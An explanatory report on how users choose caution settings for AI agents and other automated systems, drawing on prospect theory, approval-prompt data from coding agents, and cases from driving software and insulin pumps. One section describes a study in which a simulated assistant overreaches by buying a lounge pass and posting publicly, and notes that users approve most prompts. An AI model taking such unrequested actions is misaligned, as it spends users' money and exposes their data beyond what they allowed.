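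In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often their current situation, rather than by how much they end up with. They also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. The students would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they stood to win about $202. In the fitted model, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. People also become less sensitive as amounts grow, so losing $200 feels less than twice as bad as losing $100.

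The theory then multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. For a simple chance p of a loss, the weight is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where δ is a number that researchers estimate from people's choices. If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimate for losses was 0.69, which gives these weights.

| Chance of a loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by chance |
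|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8 |

The weights also explain the certainty effect, the extra value people place on a guaranteed outcome, as in the Allais choices described earlier. Cutting an error rate from 1% to zero lowers its weight by four percentage points, compared with one point for a cut from 11% to 10%.

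A survey about insurance suggests how strong this effect can be. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay up to $700 a year for full cover, but only $500 if there was a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay out after a fire. Expected utility theory, with an ordinary aversion to risk, predicts a price of about $693 for the second policy. When asked about insuring an international investment, 75 money managers wanted 25% off for the same 1% chance of not being paid. The questions were hypothetical, but the discounts were far larger than any realistic aversion to risk could explain.

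People who buy an assistant may react in the same way. They could value "always asks before paying" much more than "asks before 99% of payments", so a company has a reason to advertise its approval step as a guarantee. But the step can't guarantee that every purchase is right, because users sometimes approve mistakes.

### What the weights do to the decision to ask

Suppose again that a wrong purchase costs the user £50 and a question costs £0.50, or 1% of the loss. Under the cost rule, the agent should ask when the chance of error is above 1%. If the user replaces that chance with its decision weight and changes nothing else, they will want a question whenever the weight is above 1%, which happens when the chance is above about 0.13%. The confidence threshold rises from 99% to 99.87%, and the user becomes willing to answer more than 750 questions, instead of 100, to prevent one wrong purchase.

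This calculation leaves out the rest of prospect theory. Because people are less sensitive to larger amounts, a £50 loss feels only about 58 times as bad as a £0.50 loss in the fitted model. This raises the tolerance to about 0.29%, which is still more than three times as strict as the cost rule. If the user sees both the question and the wrong purchase as losses, loss aversion makes no difference because it multiplies both by 2.25. But if the user's reference point is an assistant that always asks, each question avoided is a small gain, only the error counts as a loss, and the tolerance falls to about 0.09%.

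Reference points may matter less when people have real money at stake. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, tested undergraduates and MBA students who could lose money. Most of them ignored whether an outcome was described as a loss and behaved as if they were judging the net payment.

The weights for very small chances are also uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman say their formula fits well between 5% and 95%, so the figures for 1% and 0.1% come from extending the curve. Their data at 1% are uneven. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, which is 1.5 times the average loss. For a 1% chance of losing $400, the equivalent sure loss was $14, or 3.5 times the average loss. The fitted model predicts about $5 for the first and $10 for the second.

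Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* provides some direct evidence for a 0.1% chance. It describes a question from the 1979 research in which people chose between a sure loss of 5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The two options are equally bad on average, as asking and acting are when the agent's chance of error is exactly at the threshold. Roughly four in five people chose the sure loss, which corresponds to asking, but this was a single hypothetical choice.

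Users might also choose differently if they considered a year of actions rather than a single one. People tend to gamble when a loss is likely. Students in a study by Tversky and Kahneman treated a 90% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $155, although the average loss is $180. If an assistant gets each purchase right 99% of the time and makes 230 purchases in a year, it has about a 90% chance of making at least one mistake. A user who considers the purchases one at a time may therefore set a tolerance that is too strict, but may set one that is too loose after hearing that a mistake this year is very likely.

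### Some people ignore small risks

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, found both responses in one experiment. Participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the average loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the average loss of four cents. The same split appeared when the loss was $40, and it persisted through 50 rounds. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, interpret the zero bids to mean that some people consider the risk too small to matter.

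People remain split when the stakes are larger. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012), an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. For these vague risks, making the loss 1,000 times as likely barely changed what people would pay. The amount depended far more on how much they worried than on how likely they thought the loss was.

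If users of AI agents resemble the people in the experiment, a company can't design a setting for the typical user. Some people will choose the loosest option because errors seem too rare to think about, while others will want to approve every action. A setting based on the average of their choices might look sensible but suit almost nobody. Most users also face vague odds, because a mode such as "Allow low-risk actions" comes with no error rate. The experiment suggests that vague odds lead fewer people to ignore the risk and make those who worry about it stricter.

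People can also be insensitive to differences between small probabilities. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people could tell safer chemical plants from more dangerous ones when given the likelihood of a serious accident at a plant, with comparisons such as deaths in car accidents. The researchers concluded that people need fairly rich context, including comparison cases from elsewhere on the probability scale that evoke their own feelings of risk. An assistant's settings page could follow this advice by comparing the assistant's error rate with something the user knows, such as how often they send an email to the wrong person.

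### Reading about a risk and living with it

All of these choices start from a description of the risk, but people who learn about a risk from experience often choose differently. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Their doctor knows the same figure, but has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen one have a seizure.

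To test whether this matters, they gave six choices to 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel. Half of the students read the odds. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked, seeing a randomly drawn outcome each time, before they made a choice that counted. In one problem, which closely resembles the decision to ask or act, students chose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss is slightly better on average. It was chosen by 64% of the students who had read the odds, but only 28% of those who had learned them from the buttons. Each figure comes from 25 students, but the gap was statistically significant in five of the six problems, and all six gaps were in the direction we would expect if people give rare events less weight after experience.

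Much of this may be due to small samples, because people who have never seen a loss have no reason to take it into account. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in total, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied.

But small samples can't be the whole explanation, because experience changes choices even when people also know the odds. Erev reports an experiment in which people chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, which are equally bad on average. They chose the gamble 49% of the time before they saw any results and 65% of the time after five rounds of feedback. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) describes a systematic difference between choices based on described odds and choices based on experience, across more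 than a decade of research. Its examples of learning from experience include testing unfinished software.

These findings suggest that users who choose a tolerance from a description will tend to set it too strictly, then loosen it too far after a run without errors. This is an inference, since none of the experiments involved an AI agent. The evidence for loosening is stronger than the evidence for starting too strictly, because people in Erev's experiment were almost evenly divided before they had any feedback, and some people in the insurance experiments ignored the risk from the beginning. Researchers could test the prediction directly with records of how users change their permissions.

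Long runs without errors are common even when the maker has stated the agent's error rate accurately. At a 1% error rate, a run of 68 actions is more likely than not to be free of errors. At 0.1%, the same is true of a run of 692 actions, which is about two weeks of use for an assistant that takes 50 actions a day. If the user counts only purchases, at 20 a month, 692 purchases take nearly three years.

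Loosening the tolerance after a run of successes can still be reasonable. A user who doesn't trust the company's figures learns something from each success, and about 300 in a row would be strong evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But a user who already believed the company's figure of 0.1% learns almost nothing from two good weeks, because they would have expected them. The successes must also come from the same kind of action, since hundreds of correct calendar entries are little evidence that the assistant will delete the right file.

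Setting the error tolerance too loose can cost much more than setting it too strict. In the earlier example of one month's actions, asking about every purchase cost £5 more than it saved, while allowing every file deletion without asking cost £45 more than asking.

How users will react after an error is less clear. Erev describes experiments in which 128 people chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons, one safe and one risky. They were least likely to react to a rare and extreme result three rounds after it, and most likely to react 11 to 16 rounds after it. One explanation is that people look for past situations that resemble the present one, and the rounds just after a rare event resemble very few others. If users of an assistant behave like this, their caution could peak well after the mistake that caused it. But a deleted inbox is more memorable than a lost point in a game, and might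 affect users immediately.

### Measuring a user's attitude to risk

A company could give each user a short quiz on their attitude to risk and work out a tolerance from the answers, instead of asking for one directly. However, different quizzes would give different results. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) cite evidence that people's apparent preference for risk changes considerably with the method used to measure it, and question whether it is valid to rely on a single method, as is common. Clatterbuck and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their work on AI agents, and add that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones, which is a problem for any quiz that uses imaginary bets.

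People's answers vary even when the method stays the same. When students in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued the same gamble in sessions several days apart, the correlation between their two sets of answers averaged 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Students who were cautious about unlikely losses were hardly more likely than others to be cautious about probable ones, with a correlation of 0.06. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people have no general trait of seeking or avoiding risk.

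Some of this inconsistency may come from people who misunderstand the tasks, and clearer questions would help them. Others may form an attitude only when asked, so the question partly shapes their answer. A quiz about imaginary lotteries is therefore a weak basis for deciding when an assistant may delete files. Questions about the user's own files and purchases would at least concern the risks that the setting controls, but the answers might still be unstable.

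### A mistake to correct, or a preference to respect?

If a user treats a 1% chance of error as if it were 4%, their choices alone can't settle whether the assistant should follow or correct them. Wakker and colleagues note that when every outcome is a loss, prospect theory coincides with a family of theories that rank outcomes from worst to best and weight them accordingly. Buchak's theory, which treats such weighting as rational, has the same mathematical form. A user who wants the assistant to ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.13% could therefore be misjudging a small risk or expressing a considered dislike of bad outcomes. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart.

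One way to tell them apart is to describe the same choice in two ways. If a user picks a 0.1% tolerance when shown the chance of error per action, but 2% when shown the expected errors and questions for a year, at least one of those settings doesn't reflect a stable preference. It also helps to show users how many questions they would have to answer to prevent one mistake. Someone who learns that they would answer 750 questions to avoid losing £50 may loosen the setting. If they understand this and keep the setting, the case for overriding them is weak, at least when only their own money is at risk.

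A tolerance that seems too strict may also reflect the cost of worry, which the simple rule leaves out. If worry drives people's choices, a question that relieves it has a benefit beyond preventing errors. Suppose a user would pay £0.40 to avoid worrying about an unapproved purchase. A £0.50 question then has a net cost of only £0.10, and a tolerance of 0.2% is right for them. Other measures, such as a reliable way to cancel an order, might relieve the worry more cheaply.

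Clatterbuck and colleagues mention philosophers who argue that people should ignore very improbable outcomes when making decisions. This is hard to apply to an agent, because risks that are negligible one at a time can add up. If an agent takes 50 actions a day and each has a 0.01% chance of error, a user who ignores the risk in every action is ignoring an 84% chance of at least one error within a year.

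## What do people do when an AI product lets them set its caution?

Experiments with gambles and insurance suggest that people will start too strict and loosen their settings with experience, but none involved an AI product. In a few studies, people adjusted the caution of a real or simulated assistant, and companies that sell coding agents have published records of what their customers do.

### A slider for missed meetings and false alarms

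Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built a mock Outlook inbox with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. Its two versions each classified 10 of 20 emails correctly, but one raised eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other raised two false alarms and missed eight requests. Some participants also saw a slider that ran from "fewer detections" to "more detections".

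The slider made people feel more in control. In a first study, with 116 participants after exclusions, those who had it rated their control at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for those who didn't, and 87% moved it from its starting position. In a second study, people used the assistant to handle the 20 emails. Among those whose version missed eight requests, willingness to accept the assistant fell after use by 0.8 points without the slider and 0.2 points with it. These groups were small, at 23 and 18 people, and the slider had no significant effect on acceptance of the other version.

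There is no sign that the slider improved results. People handled the emails about equally well with and without an aid, although this comparison pools the slider with two other aids, an accuracy gauge and a set of examples. The slider could hardly have helped, because people seem to have used whichever version of the assistant they were assigned, regardless of where they set the slider.

More encouragingly, people in the same study could tell which kind of error was worse for them without seeing any probabilities. They preferred the version that missed fewer meeting requests, although Kocielnik and colleagues had expected them to prefer the one with fewer false alarms, as many practitioners would. The preference probably arose because people can ignore a wrong highlight in a moment but have to schedule a missed request by hand. They also rated the preferred version as more accurate (71%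 against 58%). The rating scale was for how often the assistant correctly detected meetings, and the preferred version found five of seven requests while the other found five of 13. People had therefore noticed a real difference, even though both versions were right half the time.

Control can also affect whether people use a system at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), people chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference, so people seem to have wanted some control rather than a lot of it. A company therefore has a commercial reason to offer a caution setting even if the setting does little.

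### Rules written in advance

The most direct evidence about ordinary users of agents comes from Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the experiment with a scripted day of 18 actions. In August 2026 Yan recruited US adults who don't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant that sorted their email, got them to the airport and wrapped up their travel plans. The seven overreach actions included buying a $25 lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling. The final sample of 113 people used one of three designs:

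- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people decided only the ten actions that an AI model had passed on to them, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

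| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the model reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

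The rules did little because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 245 overreach actions the group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and users approved 133 of them, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

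It is less clear why these users said yes more often than the others. The people most likely to refuse may have already set "never" and so seen no prompt, but that can't explain the whole difference, because counting every action blocked by a "never" rule as a refusal still gives an approval rate of 58%, well above 40%. Tiredness is also an unlikely explanation, since people with rules saw fewer prompts and spent slightly longer on each (about nine seconds, compared with eight). Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't test this.

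Not every approval was a mistake, either, since someone offered $12 travel insurance may want it. Even among people who approved each action individually, 88% let the assistant phone the airport. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day, participants said how an assistant should handle eight example actions. In 56 cases, they answered "never" to an example but then set an "ask" rule, so the assistant asked them about the matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

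The task didn't require the assistant to read bank records or private messages, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask", and they then approved 32 of the assistant's 46 requests to read such information. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because they couldn't have known in advance that they would never need an exception, but it may have protected them much less than they expected.

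Yan assigned people to the designs at random at first, then recruited more people only for the group that set rules, so 19 of its 35 members were not randomly assigned. This flaw doesn't seem to have produced the result, because the gap was larger without those 19, at 25 points (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). More importantly, nobody's own money or messages were at stake, and the session was too short to show how people revise their rules. The designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show that writing rules makes people less careful.

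The four categories were also broad. In three of them, "never" would have blocked something the user had requested and "allow" would have permitted overreach, so a sensible person would lean towards "ask". Narrower rules might work better, but software would have to apply them correctly. In the experiment, a researcher had checked each action's category. When Yan had a language model sort real tools into categories, its sorting let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

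As with the email slider, people's sense of control was a poor indicator of the results. All three groups reported feeling a lot of control, with no reliable difference between them.

### What programmers do with approval prompts

Coding agents provide much larger samples, although most of their users are programmers, who should understand the agents' actions better than the public does. These users approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report 97.1% for one week of use of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. One user complained, "I am really tired of approving every single request."

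Many users turn off the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all of them off, as do 13.4% of Kiro sessions. About half of active Claude Code command-line users have also written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. Yan's participants rarely chose "allow", but they were deciding for a simulated day, and these programmers had already worked with the prompts.

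Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. The increase fits the prediction that people become more tolerant of errors after a run of successes, but it doesn't show whether they become too tolerant.

Experienced users also interrupt more. People with about ten sessions stop the agent in 5% of turns (the agent's work between two user messages), and more experienced users stop it in about 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as users switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

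### Fatigue or earned trust?

These records have two plausible readings. People may see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve (approval fatigue), or they may have learned that the agent is usually right and see no point in checking every step (earned trust).

Approval rates alone don't show how well people review an agent's requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times, and a careful person would refuse 30 of the requests. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of the requests. So does someone who refuses 30 at random, but that person catches only about one of the bad requests. To tell the two reviewers apart, we have to know which requests they should have refused.

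*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends several useful measures, including how long people take to approve a proposal, how often they edit or refuse one, and how good their reviews are when someone checks a sample. It also recommends slipping in harmless but wrong proposals, which the software blocks if the reviewer approves them. If approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than it is set to be.

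Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is the best evidence for fatigue. But five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to read carefully, and real users may do better. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic reviewer.

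Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they are still willing to reject what the agent proposes. They may read plans more closely because plans are rarer and easier to understand than shell commands. They may also disagree with plans more often, since plans involve matters of taste and most commands are routine.

The rise in interruptions supports the view that trust is earned, because people who had stopped paying attention would not interrupt more. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But not every interruption is a safety check. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck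 or excessive (17%). The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, in which case the trend partly reflects who keeps using the product.

Independent data suggest that users do a lot of their supervision after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. The developers interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns but pushed back on its work in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. This approach suits code, which a programmer can revise before using, but not an assistant that has already sent a contract to the wrong person.

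Acceptance rates in the same data are hard to interpret. Developers who left almost all the writing to the agent kept 65% of its code, compared with 56% for those who shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent may have done better work for the first group, or those developers may have checked it less. The first group's code introduced about 3.2 times as many security flaws per line as code that developers and agents wrote together. That suggests less checking, though the two groups may also have worked on different kinds of projects.

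Each reading probably describes a different decision. Programmers who turn off prompts after hundreds of sessions have some grounds for their trust, and many continue to watch the work. When prompts are on, people seem to read few of them, even before they have seen many. An approval doesn't reveal the user's error tolerance in either case. A 97% approval rate would include any requests that users approved without reading, so it doesn't show that they were happy with 97% of the agent's actions.

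### The setting people start with

All these figures depend on the product's default setting. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, so anyone who ran it without approval prompts had chosen to. Anthropic acknowledges that the increase with experience may partly reflect users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Kiro has a similar reviewer, but Giri and Raina say it is off by default. People who never open their settings therefore get a different level of caution depending on which company's product they use.

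It is unclear how many people would change a default they disliked. In the email study, 87% moved the slider, but they didn't have to find it in a menu first. Among Claude Code users with 750 sessions' experience, nearly 60% of sessions still involved some manual approval. Some of those users will have wanted the prompts, and others may never have looked for a way to turn them off. To measure the effect of the default, a company would have to start similar users on different settings and see how many switched.

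### Which decisions people want to keep

Surveys and small studies suggest that people want different amounts of caution for different tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do. Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios, one from each area of life. They wanted AI to do more in communication and travel, and less in mental health, physical health and professional work.

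People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task. They wanted to delegate less when they feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. An error tolerance doesn't account for fulfilment, since someone who enjoys planning a trip may want to keep doing it even if the agent never makes a mistake.

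People can also be willing to delegate a task but still want to make the final decision. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, a real agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average rating was 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for finding a deadline in a folder, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission.

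The assignment check had the lowest score, 2.40, although the researchers had rated it the highest-stakes task. The agent only had to identify the right file, and the student could verify it before submitting anything. An email, by contrast, reaches another person and can't be recalled. The study had only one task of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility to others, but the results suggest that students considered more than how bad an error could be.

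All 20 students named sending the email without a check as a risk of the task, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had explicitly told the agent to send the email but still thought the agent should have paused first. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when users are unhappy that the agent acted without permission, even though it acted well.

The students wanted the agent to ask for approval, but they never used a version that did, so their ratings don't show how they would respond to its prompts. If they behaved like the participants in Yan's experiment, they would approve most of what the agent proposed. The prompt might still be worth having because it leaves the decision with the person in whose name the email goes out, but it can't be counted on to catch many errors.

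### Has anyone tested a percentage?

None of these studies asked lay users to choose a numerical reliability target for an agent and then measured how often it deferred to them. Kocielnik and colleagues offered a slider that had no numbers and apparently controlled nothing. Yan's participants chose among three rules. The company records cover prompts and modes, and most of the users in them are programmers. We therefore still don't know whether an ordinary person who picks 99.9% over 99% would be content with the questions the agent would then ask.

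A researcher could test this with an agent whose confidence is well calibrated. Participants would choose a target for their own email and purchases. Some would see only a percentage, and others would see the expected number of errors and questions per year. They would then use the agent for several weeks and be free to change the target. The researcher could compare their settings with the thresholds implied by how bad they say an error is relative to a question.

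Such a study would also have to count the errors that users approve. Suppose a participant picks a strict target, and the agent asks the participant to approve 100 actions in a month, ten of them wrong. If the participant refuses wrong actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, about nine of the ten will go ahead.

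## What happens when users set the risk level of cars, insulin pumps and investments?

For years, drivers, people with diabetes and investors have told an automated system or a hired expert how much risk to take, so these fields offer longer experience than AI agents do. In all three, someone else decides which choices are available.

### Driving profiles

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), drives the car while a person behind the wheel supervises. In early 2022, drivers testing it could choose among three profiles, which Motor Authority lists as Chill, Average and Assertive. According to Insurance Journal (2022), drivers who picked Assertive opted in to a "rolling stop" at stop signs, which appeared to break state laws requiring a complete halt. The Drive reports that the function required either Average or Assertive.

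*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists the careful conditions Tesla had put on the function. The car could roll through an all-way stop only below 5.6 miles per hour, with good visibility, on roads with limits of 30 miles per hour or less, and with no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crash or injury that the function had caused. After two meetings with the regulator, it nevertheless recalled all 53,822 cars with the test software and removed the function through an update, stating that rolling through a stop may increase the risk of a collision. Drivers who wanted the function lost it too, which is easy to defend because pedestrians had no say in which profile a driver chose.

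A year later Tesla again recalled every car with the test software, which by then meant 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) reports that the system didn't always obey speed limits, and could go straight from a turn-only lane or fail to stop fully at stop signs. This recall applied regardless of which profile the driver had chosen.

Tesla went on offering faster profiles, and in October 2025 it was promoting one called "Mad Max", with higher speeds and more lane changes than its "Hurry" profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Some drivers reported that it could exceed posted speed limits. NHTSA asked Tesla for information but said the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier that month, the agency had opened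 an investigation into 2.9 million cars with FSD, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those counts cover the whole system, so we can't tell from them whether drivers on the faster profiles crash more.

Holding the driver responsible makes less sense when the occupant isn't driving. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described deaths in cars that reportedly had Tesla's FSD or Autopilot switched on. Because the federal records are partly redacted, a driver choosing between profiles has little to go on except the names and the feel of the ride.

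### How safe people say a driverless car must be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally acceptable. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of that of current traffic. To make the comparison, the researchers had half of the participants rate how acceptable various death rates would be with human drivers, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, while the other half rated the same rates for self-driving cars. They then compared the death rates that the same share of each group would accept.

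The survey gave similar results in South Korea, where *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) found a ratio of 5.5 for deaths, 4.0 for injuries and 3.5 for property damage. But the Korean answers also show why what people say they would accept is a doubtful basis for a setting. Half of the participants would accept a yearly risk of death from human drivers of about 1 in 100,000, yet people in South Korea still use the roads when the actual risk is about eight times as high. They tolerate the higher risk because they need to get around, and the survey did not require them to give up any travel in return for more safety.

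In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Of the 873 who answered, only 11% would accept a car that was 10% safer. One likely reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves more highly demanded safer cars. Another is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it does as well as a person. In a later experiment with 1,925 people, participants on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, but a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

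In that experiment, the researchers also told half of the participants that most people think they drive better than average. This lowered their ratings of their own driving by about 12 percentile points and made them less demanding of human drivers, but it had no detectable effect on what they demanded of self-driving cars. Overconfidence may therefore explain less of the strictness than the survey suggested. Liu, Wang and Vincent tested a different explanation by describing a human driver and a self-driving car with equal safety records. People were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving car because they trusted it less, and stronger fear did not account for the difference.

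Low trust isn't necessarily a bias. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take billions of miles to establish how safe self-driving cars are relative to human drivers, and more if the difference is small. If a manufacturer says its cars are 10% safer, someone could reasonably ask for a wide margin in case the figure is wrong. But a RAND study cited in the same paper estimated that releasing the cars once they are 10% safer, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The answers were also hypothetical, and Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after getting in, sometimes too much.

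### Glucose targets

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). In an automated delivery system, a sensor tracks their glucose and software adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. The user sets the glucose level the software aims for, in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

A lower target means more insulin, which reduces the time a user spends with high blood sugar but increases the time spent with low blood sugar. Low blood sugar can quickly make a person confused or unconscious. High blood sugar damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years and can also cause an acute emergency called ketoacidosis. Doctors have agreed on what counts as a good balance, and *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* lists the usual goals: more than 70% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, less than 25% above 180, less than 4%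 below 70, and less than 1% below 54. Users can therefore check their choice of target against a public standard, which does not exist for Tesla's profiles or an AI agent's modes.

Manufacturers and regulators decide how far users can move the glucose target. CamAPS FX, a phone app, defaults to 105 mg/dL and lets users set any whole number from 80 to 198, varying it by time of day. Omnipod 5 used to offer five targets, from 110 to 150. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an update that added a sixth target of 100, and the manufacturer, Insulet, began shipping it in June 2026, as Debbarma (2026) reports. The lowest target on Medtronic's MiniMed 780G is also 100. Of these three products, only CamAPS FX lets a patient aim for 85.

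Ware, Bergford and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, matched the glucose readings of 8,604 CamAPS FX users in 11 countries to the target each person had set at the time. One person can appear in several rows of this table.

| Target (mg/dL) | Users | Time in range (70–180) | Time low (below 70) | Time high (above 180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–89 | 378 | 81% | 4.5% | 14% |
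| 90–99 | 1,407 | 77% | 3.0% | 19% |
| 100–119 (includes the default) | 6,038 | 72% | 2.2% | 25% |
| 120–139 | 2,820 | 69% | 1.7% | 29% |
| 140–159 | 1,167 | 64% | 1.4% | 34% |
| 160–179 | 392 | 60% | 0.9% | 38% |
| 180–199 | 230 | 54% | 0.8% | 44% |

The setting does roughly what a user would expect. The band just below the default is associated with about 70 more minutes a day of glucose in range, and about 12 more minutes of low glucose, than the default band. Only the lowest band exceeds the 4% limit on time with low glucose. Users rarely chose the extremes. The default band accounted for 62% of the data, the lowest for 2% and the highest for under 1%.

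The same glucose target carries a different risk for different people. In the default target band, children aged six or under spent 3.6% of the time with low glucose and 65% in range, while adults over 65 spent 1.3% low and 78% in range. Raising the target also stops reducing the time spent low at some point. Young children spent 2.0% of the time low in each of the two highest bands.

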